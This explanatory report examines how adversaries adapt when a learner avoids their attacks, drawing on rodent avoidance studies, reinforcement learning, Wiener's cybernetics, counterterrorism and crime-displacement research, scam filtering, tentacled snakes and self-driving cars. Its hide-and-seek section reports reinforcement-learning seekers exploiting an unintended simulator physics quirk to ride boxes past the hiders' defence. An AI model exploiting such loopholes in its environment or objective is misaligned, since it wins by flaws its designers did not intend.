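# How intelligent adversaries respond when an agent learns to avoid their attacks

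## What is learned avoidance, and what does it assume about the source of harm?

Learned avoidance is an agent's tendency, acquired from experience, to stay away from actions or situations that harm has followed before. Psychologists study it mostly in rats and mice, in part because excessive avoidance seems to contribute to anxiety disorders. Programmers produce it in software that learns from reward and punishment. In both settings the harm usually comes from something that gains nothing from it, such as an electrified floor or a line of code that subtracts points. An opponent such as a burglar, army or hacker, however, gains from its victim's mistakes. It has good reason to notice when the victim stops making them, and it can then look for a new attack or exploit the victim's caution. In this report, the *learner* is the agent that changes its behaviour in response to past rewards and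 harms, and the *adversary* is the opponent that gains from the learner's losses or mistakes.

### Avoidance in the laboratory

In the standard experiment, a rat stands in one half of a box whose grid floor can give its feet a small shock, and an opening leads to the other half. Running through the opening after the shock starts is called escape, while running through early enough to prevent the shock is called active avoidance. In passive avoidance, the experimenter puts the rat on a platform above the grid, and the rat avoids the shock by not stepping down. A tone or light usually comes before the shock, but rats can learn to avoid shocks without a warning. On one common schedule, they learn to keep running when shocks come every five seconds and each run across the box postpones the next shock for thirty seconds.

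Learned behaviour tends to fade when the consequence that taught it no longer comes, which psychologists call extinction. Pavlov's dog, which had learned to salivate at the sound of a metronome, stopped after hearing it many times without getting food. The old response is seldom lost permanently, though. *Prefrontal cortex, amygdala, and threat processing*, a review of the neuroscience, lists three ways it can return: by itself after a while (spontaneous recovery), in different surroundings (renewal), or after the original harm happens again (reinstatement).

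Avoidance can interfere with extinction. A rat that runs to the far side of the box in time feels no shock, so it cannot tell whether the experimenter has unplugged the grid. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes an experiment that shows this. Rodents first learned that a light meant an inescapable shock about ten seconds later. The experimenters then opened an escape route and switched off the shocks at the same time. The animals still learned to jump to the safe side, and they jumped sooner and sooner over the first twenty trials, although no shock ever came again. It took about 270 trials before they stayed past the moment when the shock used to arrive.

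Researchers try to undo learned avoidance in the laboratory by blocking the rat's escape, so that it has to stay and find out whether the harm still comes. In *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model*, rats had learned to climb onto a platform when a tone sounded. The experimenters then blocked the platform with a Plexiglas barrier and played tones without shocks for four days. Rats with eight days of avoidance training calmed down faster than rats with twenty, which still froze more at the tone on the fourth day. Longer training may have made it harder for the rats to learn that the tone no longer meant a shock. The experimenters think that losing access to the platform made the overtrained rats generally anxious.

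Whether avoidance maintains fear is less settled than therapists tend to assume. López-Moraga, Luyten and Beckers (2024), in *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats*, used a similar platform task and found that being able to avoid during training did not significantly affect how fear of the tone faded afterwards, whether or not the platform remained available. They suggest that avoidance does less damage when it requires a realistic sacrifice, as it did for their rats. This is a null result in male rats only, and it needs replication. With or without fear, however, an agent that never takes an action gets no new information about it.

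### Avoidance in a learning program

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. What the program has learned at any stage is a *policy*, a rule that says what an agent does in each situation. Behind the policy there is commonly a table of estimates of how well each action pays. After every try the program moves the estimate part of the way toward the result:

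new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest result counts. Punishment is a negative reward, and enough of it lowers the estimate for the punished action below the estimate for some alternative. The program then switches to the alternative, which an onlooker sees as avoidance. *Computation in Psychotherapy* models the jumping rodents similarly. It divides the time between the light and the shock into a series of moments. The last moment is bad, so the one before it becomes bad too, and so on back toward the light, until jumping is less bad than staying, even though it takes a little effort.

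*On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) gives a small example of how such estimates can go wrong. An agent has two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 5 for its first *n* uses, then −10 for the next *n*, and repeats this cycle forever. With *n* set at 800 and α at 0.25, Ameloot had a standard algorithm called Q-learning alternate between the two actions. Its estimate for the second action rose during each run of 5s and fell sharply during each run of −10s, so the algorithm never settled on which action was better.

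A program that chooses its own actions would get stuck instead. Suppose it considers only the next reward, and its estimate for the second action is 5 after a long good spell. The first −10 lowers the estimate to 1.25, and the next lowers it to about −1.56, below the sure 1 from the other action. If the program always takes the action with the better estimate, it now drops the second action, and the estimate never changes because only another try could update it. On Ameloot's schedule this is lucky, since the next good spell comes only after 798 more punishments. If the danger had passed after a day, the program would keep missing the second action's better rewards. The usual solution is to retry bad-looking actions now and then, which brings another punishment whenever the danger is still there.

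Ameloot takes the opposite approach. His own algorithm, A-learning, permanently removes an action the first time it brings punishment or leads to a situation where every action has already been removed. If some policy avoids punishment forever, A-learning is guaranteed to preserve it. This guarantee depends on his definition of a task, which fixes the list of situations and actions that can bring punishment. If an adversary can change that list, the guarantee offers no protection. The agent removes the first action, the adversary moves the punishment to the second, the agent removes that too, and eventually it has no actions left, which Ameloot calls being "blocked".

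### Wiener's two devils

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made the relevant distinction more than seventy years ago. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he described the scientist as playing a game against disorder, and asked whether disorder was a Manichaean devil or an Augustinian one. The Manichaeans believed that good and evil were opposing forces, while Augustine thought evil was only the absence of good.

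Wiener's Manichaean devil is an opponent who means to win. He hides his policy, changes it as soon as anyone shows signs of working it out, and bluffs like a poker player, partly so that the other side can never be sure he isn't bluffing. The Augustinian devil may be very hard to figure out, but once someone does, "it will not alter its policy on a matter already decided" just to cause more confusion. Wiener considered nature an Augustinian devil and quoted Einstein in support: "The Lord is subtle, but he isn't simply mean."

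How one ought to work depends on whether an opponent can exploit one's mistakes. Wiener wrote that a physicist's work is governed by his best moments and a chess player's by his worst. A physicist can have many bad days and still succeed with one good idea, because nature does not respond to his mistakes, while a chess player who lapses once loses to an alert opponent. Learned avoidance assumes that the source of harm is like nature in this respect. It uses past harm to predict where harm will occur, which is sound as long as the learner's conclusion does not affect the source.

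Computer scientists make nearly the same distinction in the theory of online learning, where a program makes a series of decisions and observes its losses as it goes. An *oblivious adversary* is a source of harm whose behaviour does not depend on the learner's past actions. In *Oracle-Efficient Hybrid Online Learning with Unknown Distribution* (2024), for example, it must fix its whole sequence of moves, however harmful or changeable, before the game begins. An *adaptive adversary* is an opponent that can respond to what the learner has done. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) places both on a scale of memory, from none for the oblivious adversary to unlimited for the adaptive one. *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (2018) studies adversaries between these extremes, for which the loss from a move can depend on the learner's last *m* moves as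 well as the present one.

Some of these in-between adversaries fit neither devil well. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), the adversary responds to the learner's last *m* policies by a fixed rule, so a learner who keeps one policy for *m* rounds gets the same response from then on. Like the Manichaean devil, this adversary changes its behavior when the learner does. But its rule never changes, and a patient learner might work it out. The historian of science Peter Galison, talking to Najafi in *The Ontology of the Enemy*, described the Augustinian devil in roughly this way, as an enemy who calculates but cannot change the rules.

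That reading fits Wiener's war work. He had tried to build a device that would track how a bomber pilot flew and predict where the plane would be when the anti-aircraft shell reached it, up to twenty seconds later. This could work only if the pilot's habits stayed the same while the shell was in the air. According to Galison, Wiener never got the device to predict more than a couple of seconds ahead.

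A source of harm can be adaptive without having a mind. Wiener remarked that a germ may mutate just as medicine seems to have beaten it, and appear to have planned it. Germs meet the definition because drugs change which of them survive, so the germs doctors treat next year depend on what doctors prescribed this year.

A learner should not always assume the worst. Wiener thought that a scientist who suspected nature of trickery would waste his effort guarding against an opponent that doesn't exist. In the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961), he extended the point to war. A player who follows John von Neumann's theory of games tends to be as cautious as if the opponent were perfect. According to Wiener, Napoleon in Italy and Nelson at sea did better than such caution would have allowed, because they knew from their opponents' records which replies those opponents could not make.

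The same chapter of *Cybernetics* describes how a mongoose fights a cobra. The mongoose has no immunity to the venom, and Wiener saw no reason to think it faster or more accurate than the snake, yet it almost always wins. It feints, the snake strikes, the mongoose dodges, and the two settle into a rhythm. The mongoose feints earlier and earlier relative to the strikes, until it bites through the cobra's brain while the snake is extended and cannot move quickly. Wiener's explanation was that the cobra makes each strike without regard to earlier ones, while the mongoose acts on its memory of a fair stretch of the fight. He had seen one such fight and some films of others, and he declined to vouch for his interpretation, so the story only illustrates how an effective attack can become a weakness once the opponent has learned its timing.

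Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc*, more or less treats this as an argument for learning. A trick that beats a rigid chess machine once will beat it every time, but old tricks stop working against a machine that revises its play in light of past games. A. L. Samuel's checkers program at IBM, an early learning machine, could beat him rather consistently after a day or so of practice, though he was no expert and regained the advantage with more study. But a learning rule is itself a regularity, so an opponent who knows it can predict how the learner will change its play and prepare for that change.

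### Two routes and an ambush

For example, a learner makes the same trip every day and can take route A, which carries a penalty of 1, or the longer route B, which carries a penalty of 3. Each day an ambusher waits on one of the two routes, and running into the ambush adds 10. The ambusher wants to maximize the learner's penalties.

| | No ambush | Ambush |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | 1 | 11 |
| Route B | 3 | 13 |

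Suppose first that the ambusher always sits on A. The learner takes A once, loses 11, and from then on takes B, losing 3 a trip. Taking B is its *best response*, the action with the highest payoff against a given behaviour of the other side, and learned avoidance finds it after one bad trip. The learner has the same weakness as the rats. If the ambusher goes home, the learner keeps losing 3 a trip on B when it would lose only 1 on A, and it never discovers the change.

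If the ambusher then notices that road A is empty and moves to road B, the learner, still avoiding A, loses 13 per trip. It would have lost 11 per trip if it had learned nothing and stayed on A with the ambusher.

The natural fix is to relearn faster, by having the learner switch routes after every ambush. This works well against an ambusher who seldom moves, but one who foresees the rule waits on the other route each time. The learner loses 11 on A, switches to B and loses 13, then switches back, for an average loss of 12 per trip. A traveller who took A every day would lose at most 11 per trip. The learner can't react any faster, since it already switches after a single trip, and each switch takes it where the ambusher expects it.

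The usual yardstick for learners of this kind is *regret*: how much worse the learner did than the best single action would have done against the same sequence of opponent moves. Write c(r, s) for the cost of taking route r when the ambush is on s, and let r_t and s_t be the choices on day t. Then

regret = Σ c(r_t, s_t) − min_r Σ c(r, s_t)

where both sums run over all the days. With the ambusher going back and forth, A every day would have cost 11 and 1 by turns, an average of 6, and B every day an average of 8. The fast relearner paid 12, so its regret is 6 a trip. The stubborn traveller on A, with the ambusher parked there too, pays 11 when B would have cost 3, which is a regret of 8. The traveller with the smaller regret is the one who pays more.

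This odd result comes from holding the ambusher's moves fixed. If the fast relearner had kept to A, the ambusher would have stayed there too, so the average of 6 was never possible. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* therefore treats ordinary regret as meaningful only against oblivious adversaries. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that a learner can even lower its regret by making the alternatives look bad. In the example, a traveller who provoked the ambusher into posting men on both roads would lose 11 a day on A but have no regret, because taking B would now mean losing 13. Arora and colleagues propose measuring policy regret instead, which accounts for how the adversary would have reacted.

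The ambusher has an advantage because it can predict which route the learner will take. The learner can remove this advantage with a *mixed strategy*, a random choice among actions with fixed probabilities. Choosing between the two routes with a fair coin holds the expected cost to 7 wherever the ambusher waits. The example favors the ambusher by assuming that it can move without using resources, sees at once that a road has gone quiet, and knows the learner's rule exactly. A real adversary may need resources to move, may misread the empty road, or may give up.

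## What do adversaries do when an action stops working?

The ambusher in the two-route example only had to choose a road, and it could switch roads without effort. Most adversaries have more options, but using them takes effort or resources. Suppose a burglar has been getting into houses on one street through unlocked kitchen windows, and the residents start locking them. He can persist, trying windows in the hope that someone forgot to lock one. He can vary the attack by bringing a tool that forces the lock. He can switch to garden sheds, another street, or the hours when everyone is at work. He can also wait until the residents get careless again, or give up.

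In *substitution*, an adversary switches to another method, target or time after the learner has blocked its first choice. Criminologists call this displacement. The line between varying an attack and switching to a new one is blurry, but the distinction is not very important. Exploiting the learner's caution or punishing the learner for it differs from substitution because the adversary targets the avoidance itself instead of working around it.

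### Comparing expected gains

An adversary can choose among these options by comparing what each one earns on average:

expected gain = chance of success × value of success − cost of trying

Suppose a successful attack gains the adversary 10 points and loses the learner 10. The attack succeeds with probability 0.8, and the adversary uses 2 points to carry it out. The learner then learns to avoid the attack, which cuts its probability of success to 0.1. The adversary knows another attack, which succeeds with probability 0.5 and uses 3 points.

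| Option | Chance of success | Cost | Adversary's expected gain | Learner's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old attack, before avoidance | 0.8 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Old attack, after avoidance | 0.1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Alternative attack | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Alternative attack, if it costs 6 | 0.5 | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Giving up | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The old attack is no longer worthwhile, so the adversary switches to the alternative, and the learner's expected loss falls from 8 to 5. A test that replayed the old attack would have given a loss of 1. If the alternative costs 6, the learner behaves the same way, but neither attack is worthwhile, so the adversary does best to give up and the learner's loss falls to 0.

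A learner can also lose more by defending too well against the old attack. If that attack succeeds with probability p, it earns the adversary 10p − 2, compared with 2 for the alternative, so the adversary keeps using it as long as p is above 0.4. A learner who cuts p to 0.45 loses 4.5 on average, but one who cuts it to 0.1 makes the adversary switch to the alternative and loses 5.

Substitution can even leave the learner worse off than before it learned. Suppose the alternative always succeeds but costs the adversary 8, for a net gain of 2. The adversary doesn't use it while the old attack nets 6. Once the old attack fails, the adversary switches to the alternative, and the learner's loss rises from 8 to 10. This can happen because the adversary chooses attacks by its gain after costs, while the learner suffers the full harm.

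Waiting mostly suits an adversary with no worthwhile alternative, since others can use their alternative in the meantime. How long it must wait depends on how slowly the learner forgets, and the jumping rodents needed hundreds of trials to forget. Against such a learner, an adversary would have to test the old attack now and then, and in the example each test lowers its payoff by 2.

All of this assumes that the adversary knows how often its attack works. An attack that normally works four times in five will fail three times in a row less than 1% of the time, so its user soon suspects that something has changed. If an attack works once in a hundred tries, fifty failures in a row are more likely than not even when nothing has changed, so an adversary that makes only a few attempts may persist because it can't tell that the attack has stopped working. Adversaries also have other sources of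 information. For example, *Beyond the Prank* (2026) reports interviews with scambaiters, who string along tech-support scammers to waste their time and expose their methods. The scambaiters said that scammers watch scambaiting content and adapt to it.

### Metal detectors and hijackers

Economists have applied this reasoning to terrorism since the 1970s. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) describes their models, in which the government chooses its defences first and the terrorists then choose their attacks. Defensive measures either increase the resources an attack requires or lower its chance of success. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Walter Enders, who helped develop this approach, compares terrorist groups to businesses. The groups have scarce resources, and when one type of attack requires more of them, they turn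 to similar types.

The best-known test concerns airport metal detectors, which US airports began installing on 5 January 1973 and airports elsewhere adopted soon afterwards. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) analyzed quarterly counts of transnational attacks (those involving more than one country) from 1968 to 1988. It used a vector autoregression, which predicts the count for each type of attack from recent counts of all types. The model also includes a variable for each policy, typically 0 before the policy starts and 1 afterwards. The variable's coefficient estimates how far the counts shifted beyond what past counts would have predicted.

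Hijackings fell, while kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges rose. *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) reports 14 fewer hijackings per quarter, almost 12 more hostage incidents away from planes, and 7 more assassinations. Together, these changes add up to about five more attacks per quarter after the metal detectors than before, though that total leaves out threats, which also fell. There had been a little over 16 hijackings per quarter worldwide before 1973, so a government that counted only hijackings would have seen a great success.

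Something similar happened after the United States fortified its embassies and missions in October 1976. Attacks on US diplomatic targets fell from about eight per quarter to just over three, but assassinations of diplomats and military personnel outside the compounds went up. Sandler thinks that the detectors and the embassy fortifications pushed terrorists toward attacks that harmed society more than the ones they prevented, much like the alternative that raised the learner's loss from 8 to 10. He therefore favours policies that reduce terrorists' resources, because these should reduce attacks of every kind.

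Some hijackers instead switched to weapons the detectors could not pick up, such as plastic guns, or bottles of flammable liquid in place of grenades. Press reports then spread each new trick to other groups. Terrorists also change their timing. According to Sandler, after a government raid they may bring forward attacks planned for later, then pause to replace what they used up. An observer could easily mistake this pause for a decision to stop attacking.

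It is hard to tell how much of this the metal detectors caused, because the study compares the years before and after 1973 and has no comparison case without detectors. Anything else that changed around that time could have moved the counts. The raw totals in Sandler's paper illustrate the difficulty. The US State Department counted 558 transnational attacks of all kinds in 1972, 345 in 1973 and 530 in 1978. Comparing 1972 with 1973 might suggest that every kind of attack had fallen, while comparing 1972 with 1978 might suggest that terrorists had fully adapted. The statistical model is meant to improve on such comparisons, but its answer depends on how one sets it up. Enders and others had earlier estimated that hijackings fell by almost eleven per quarter.

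Timing also makes it hard to judge how well a countermeasure worked. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) found that hijackings increased after several others had occurred close together, but only when the earlier ones had succeeded. This fits the expected-gain account, since would-be hijackers seem to have responded to evidence about their chances. It also means that hijackings come in waves, and governments tend to act at the height of a wave, when some decline would probably have followed anyway. The paper still found that metal detectors and police at checkpoints made new attempts less likely.

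The evidence that hijackings fell seems stronger than the evidence that other attacks rose. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley pooled five studies of airport security in 2006. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice site that rates anti-crime programmes, they found about 6 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per unit of time, with no statistically significant change in the total. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so this is weaker confirmation than it seems. Public Safety Canada, summarizing a systematic review of counter-terrorism strategies, reports that there are almost no high-quality evaluations.

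Attack totals also can't show which groups switched methods. A rise in kidnappings after 1973 could come from thwarted hijackers or from new groups that had never considered hijacking a plane. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, addressed this by studying only groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors were introduced. Using a different database, they found substitution toward some methods, targets and weapons, but declines in others where the detectors offered no protection. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, did not find support for the idea that tighter security inside the United States after September 2001 had pushed attacks onto American targets abroad.

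### Offenders who give up

The findings for ordinary crime are different. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means changing a place or a product so that a crime becomes harder, riskier or less rewarding. The review looked for both substitution and its opposite, diffusion of benefits, where crime falls in places or categories that the measure did not cover. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks the results down by type. Several evaluations covered more than one type or included more than one examination, so the total is more than 570 examinations.

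| What might change | Examinations | Substitution observed | Diffusion observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactics | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Guerette and Bowers concluded that substitution is the exception. In 13 evaluations that allowed a fuller accounting, less crime moved to another place, on average, than the measure prevented. In the arithmetic example, the learner is likewise better off after the fall from 8 to 5, even though the adversary switches.

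The near tie between 26% and 27% may not mean much. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers judged whether each evaluation contained evidence "consistent with" substitution or diffusion. Crime in neighbouring streets rises and falls for many reasons, so random variation would produce some apparent cases of both. The figures for place are harder to explain this way, because nearby crime fell considerably more often than it rose.

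The evaluators also mostly checked for changes that were easy to observe. Almost half of the examinations concerned changes in place, and fewer than one in ten concerned changes in tactics, though a clever adversary might change tactics first. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that some offenders may move to another jurisdiction or to internet fraud, where an evaluation would miss them.

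Apparent substitution can also be false. After police in Newport News, Virginia, closed a street-corner marijuana market, some people claimed that it had moved to another drug market. But that market was smaller and sold heroin, and none of the old marijuana dealers were there. The strongest studies randomly choose which places receive the police measure, so that places with and without it should differ in little else. A randomized experiment in Lowell, Massachusetts, found no significant movement of crime into the surrounding areas, but it could not rule out movement farther away.

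The expected-gain sum suggests why offenders might give up when terrorists apparently don't, especially if it includes the cost of learning a new method. Suppose it costs 20 to learn the alternative attack, which then earns 2 each time. It takes ten attacks to recover the 20, which a career criminal can expect to make but a casual thief might not. Similarly, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that career offenders and people with a drug addiction are more likely to look for other crimes, and that offenders who do switch tend to stay close to the places, targets and tactics they know. When police and street closures disrupted a street prostitution market in London, many of the women left the trade altogether because it was no longer an easy way to make money.

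Diffusion also happens because offenders rarely know how far a new measure extends. If they hear about extra patrols in one neighbourhood, they may stay away from the next one too. This is learned avoidance by the adversary, and like the rats, these offenders may never find out that the second neighbourhood is safe for them.

### Scam texts after the filters

Fraudsters who send millions of messages are at the other extreme from the casual thief. Each attempt costs them very little, and they can spread the cost of a new method over a huge number of targets. Their recent move away from ordinary text messages is a well-documented example of substitution.

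Mobile networks can scan SMS texts and block those with suspicious links. Their filters cannot read messages on two newer systems, Apple's iMessage and RCS (common on Android phones), which send encrypted messages over the internet. Krebs on Security (2025), a site that covers computer crime, reported in April that Chinese phishing groups were using both systems. Their messages bypassed the mobile networks entirely, and almost all of them arrived, at least until Apple or Google suspended the sending accounts. Ian Matthews, the founder of a cybersecurity company, says in Which?'s *How fake delivery texts fuel a fraud empire* that scammers prefer RCS "because they know it's not being filtered in transit".

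Some scammers might have moved to the newer systems even without the filters, because those systems let them send high-quality company logos or set up a group chat under a bank's name. *Insight*, from the New Zealand government's cybersecurity centre (NCSC), also says scammers are taking advantage of the new features. Whatever the reason for the move, recipients may well find the new messages more convincing than the old ones.

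GMA News' *SMS scams drop 86.6% in 2025; scammers shift to making calls* reports that scam texts in the Philippines fell from 6,157,517 in 2024 to 822,634 in 2025, according to Whoscall, a company with an anti-fraud app. Meanwhile, scammers turned to phone calls, posing as banks and lenders. Yet InsiderPH's *Smart blocks nearly 1 billion scam texts as fake tower threats rise* reports that a single carrier blocked more than 955 million scam and phishing texts in the first quarter of 2026. These figures need care because the two counts clearly measure different things. The carrier also said that scammers were using devices that imitate cell towers and send messages straight to nearby phones. Those texts never cross the carrier's network, so its filter cannot block or count them.

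Defenders sometimes leave the alternative open because closing it would hurt legitimate users. Ofcom's *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026) describes how scammers abroad often make their calls appear to come from a British number. Ofcom's guidance has covered such calls since January 2025, and phone companies may block them. The guidance exempts calls that show British mobile numbers, because a network often can't tell a scammer from a customer calling home from holiday. Ofcom thinks it very likely that a significant number of calls from abroad display faked mobile numbers. It is harder to say whether scammers switched to mobile numbers because of the guidance or used them all along.

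From July 2027, phone companies are to show such calls as coming from a withheld number unless they can verify them. In a February 2026 Ofcom survey, 24% of phone users said they were likely to answer a call from an unknown British mobile number, and 17% said the same of a withheld number. If scammers carried on calling, they would lose roughly three in ten of the people likely to pick up, and a withheld number might also make them less believable to the rest. They could instead use real British SIM cards, as some already do.

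### Hide-and-seek

In cases like these, outsiders see only fragments of what the adversary tried, but in a simulation researchers can record every move on both sides. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI did this with a game of hide-and-seek in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). The game became a standard illustration of how learning opponents drive each other to new strategies.

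One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Each game, or episode, lasted 240 time steps. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of the episode, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders received a reward of 1 at each step when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The only other incentive was a penalty for straying too far outside the play area, so agents were never directly rewarded for touching a box.

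The hiders and seekers both started with simple running and chasing. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to push boxes together or against walls and lock them, making a shelter the seekers could not enter. The seekers needed another 75 million episodes to learn to move a ramp up to the shelter and jump in. The hiders responded after only 10 million more by dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area during the preparation time and locking them there.

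Baker and colleagues expected the game to end at this point, since the seekers seemed to have lost their only tool. But after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box, and ride the box to the shelter to get in. The simulation allowed this because an agent could move itself even when it was off the ground, and any box it was holding moved with it. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building their shelter.

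The seekers found the alternatives without planning or calculating expected gains. The training algorithm made actions more frequent when reward followed them, and over millions of games this was enough. The seekers also had no reason to give up, because there was no penalty for trying and they could not leave the game. They only needed time to stumble on something that worked, which took roughly 270 million episodes after the hiders locked the ramps. Anyone who tested the defence during that period could have concluded that it was sound, as the people who built the simulation more or less did.

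When Baker and colleagues varied the layout less from game to game, fewer of the strategies appeared, and when they trained with much smaller batches of data, the hiders never learned to lock the ramps. The hiders' reward also kept falling even after they had learned the right defence, which was to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time before they had locked them all.

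## Can the avoidance itself be used against the agent?

The hijackers who took up kidnapping treated the metal detector as an obstacle to get around. Sometimes an adversary can do better by exploiting the avoidance. If a learner reliably moves away from a signal, anyone who can produce that signal can influence where the learner goes.

Suppose the traveller with two routes notices that the ambusher's horse always stands near the ambush, and from then on takes whichever road has no horse. This works until the ambusher notices, ties the horse on route A and waits on route B. The traveller then loses 13 a trip, which is worse than ignoring horses and always taking A. If the ambusher only wants route A to himself, he can leave the horse there and go home. The traveller then takes route B and loses 3 a trip instead of 1.

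In triggered avoidance, the adversary deliberately sets off a response the learner already has. This differs from manipulating what the learner learns because it works without changing the learner. It works best when the signal is easy to produce and the response is nearly always the same, like the cobra's strikes at the mongoose's feints.

### The tentacled snake

Some of the clearest measurements come from the tentacled snake, which eats only fish and exploits their escape reflex, the C-start. Catania (2012), in *Evolution of brains and behavior for optimal foraging*, explains how the reflex works. A fish has two giant nerve cells, one on either side of its brainstem. When something disturbs the water on the left, the left cell usually fires first. It contracts the muscles on the right side of the body and relaxes those on the left, so the fish bends into a C shape and swims away to the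 right. The turn begins about 7 milliseconds after the disturbance, and the fish cannot reverse it. A striking snake needs about 25 milliseconds to reach a nearby fish.

The snake hunts with its neck bent into a J, so that its head points back along its body, and waits for a fish to swim into the bend. Just before striking, it twitches the part of its body on the far side of the fish. The fish flees from the twitch and toward the snake's jaws.

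Kenneth Catania, a biologist at Vanderbilt University, discovered this in 2009 by filming four tentacled snakes with high-speed cameras as they hunted minnows. He recorded 120 trials (Vanderbilt University, *Water snake with a unique angle*, 2009). An underwater microphone picked up the pressure wave from the snake's twitch, which came 1 to 3 milliseconds before the strike (Yong, *The tentacled snake turns a fish's defence into a death march*, 2009). The fish turned toward the snake's head 78% of the time, and the snakes caught 65% of those fish, compared with 50% of the fish that turned away (Akst, *Snakes trick prey for easy meal*, 2009).

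The gap between 65% and 50% is modest, and part of it could reflect where the fish were, since Catania could not choose which way each fish turned. The snake also benefits because fish that flee toward its jaws tend to go in head first. When Catania later fed young snakes by hand, they swallowed a fish in about 15 seconds head first and 63 seconds tail first. A snake that swallows quickly is less likely to reveal itself to other fish or to its own predators.

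When a fish is at a right angle to the jaws, the twitch can't send it straight into the snake's mouth, so the snake aims to one side, where the fish's head will probably be after the turn. The snake has to choose its aim before the fish moves and cannot correct the strike on the way.

Catania (2010), in *Born Knowing*, tested whether snakes learn from experience to aim where a fish will flee. He took ten newborn snakes that had never hunted live fish and put them above a minnow, with a thin plastic sheet in between. The snake's twitch passed through the sheet and set off a C-start in 88 of 100 trials, and in 74 of those the fish turned away from the twitch. On average, the snakes aimed 5.3 millimetres to the far side of the fish's head. Two snakes also struck through glass, which blocked the pressure wave, so the fish never fled. Those snakes still aimed about 6 millimetres to the side, where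 the fish would have gone if it had responded.

The snake's aim is therefore at least partly innate, like the fish's escape. Natural selection fitted the aim to the escape over many generations. The experiments show how an adversary can profit from a predictable response, but they can't show how long a learner would keep making a response after it became harmful.

In *Tentacled snakes*, Catania argues that fish haven't evolved a defence because the snake is a "rare enemy", an idea he takes from the biologist Richard Dawkins. Most predators attack from the side where the disturbance is, so swimming away from it is usually right. Based on the snake's capture rates, turning toward its head raises a fish's risk of capture by 15 percentage points. If turning away from an ordinary predator lowers the risk by 30 points, a figure made up for this rough calculation, the reflex helps the fish overall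 as long as fewer than two-thirds of its attackers are tentacled snakes. An avoidance response can be worth keeping even when some adversary regularly exploits it.

Fish also vary their escapes a little and occasionally turn the "wrong" way, which saves some of them from the snake. This resembles a mixed strategy, though fish presumably don't choose it.

People also exploit an escape response to catch worms. Akst describes "worm grunters", who collect earthworms for bait by making the soil vibrate. The worms flee to the surface as if a mole were coming, and the grunters pick them up.

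### Cars that always stop

A self-driving car that stops whenever someone is in its way has a similar weakness, because anyone can make it stop by stepping off the kerb. Its designers chose this response, so it isn't strictly learned avoidance either. Millard-Ball (2018) analysed the interaction between pedestrians and such cars as a game of chicken in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*. In the usual version of the game, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. At a crossing, the pedestrian and the car each benefit from going first, but a collision is the worst outcome for both.

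A pedestrian usually gives way to a human driver, even when the law is on the pedestrian's side. The driver almost certainly doesn't want to hit anyone, but might be drunk or looking at a phone, and the pedestrian has far more to lose. When Millard-Ball replaced the human driver with a self-driving car in his model, the pedestrian went first and won. He remarks in a summary for planners, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), that a good way to win at chicken is to prefer death to losing. A cautious car can't credibly threaten to hit the pedestrian rather than give way.

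The argument depends on a threshold. Suppose crossing at once is worth 1 to the pedestrian, a collision costs 100, and waiting is worth 0. If the car fails to stop with probability p, then

expected gain from stepping out = (1 − p) × 1 − p × 100 = 1 − 101p

This is positive when p is below 1 in 101.

| Chance that the car fails to stop | Pedestrian's expected gain |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | −4.05 |
| 1 in 50 | −1.02 |
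| 1 in 101 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.90 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 |

A carmaker that reduces the failure rate from 1 in 50 to 1 in 1,000 makes each encounter much safer, but also makes it worthwhile for some pedestrians to step in front of the car. Pedestrians who fear a collision more need a more reliable car. If a collision is a million times worse than waiting, stepping out is worthwhile only when the failure rate is below about one in a million, so a sensible adult might still wait. But walking up to a car that has already stopped carries almost no risk, so even a small gain, such as the fun of annoying the passengers, is enough to make it worthwhile.

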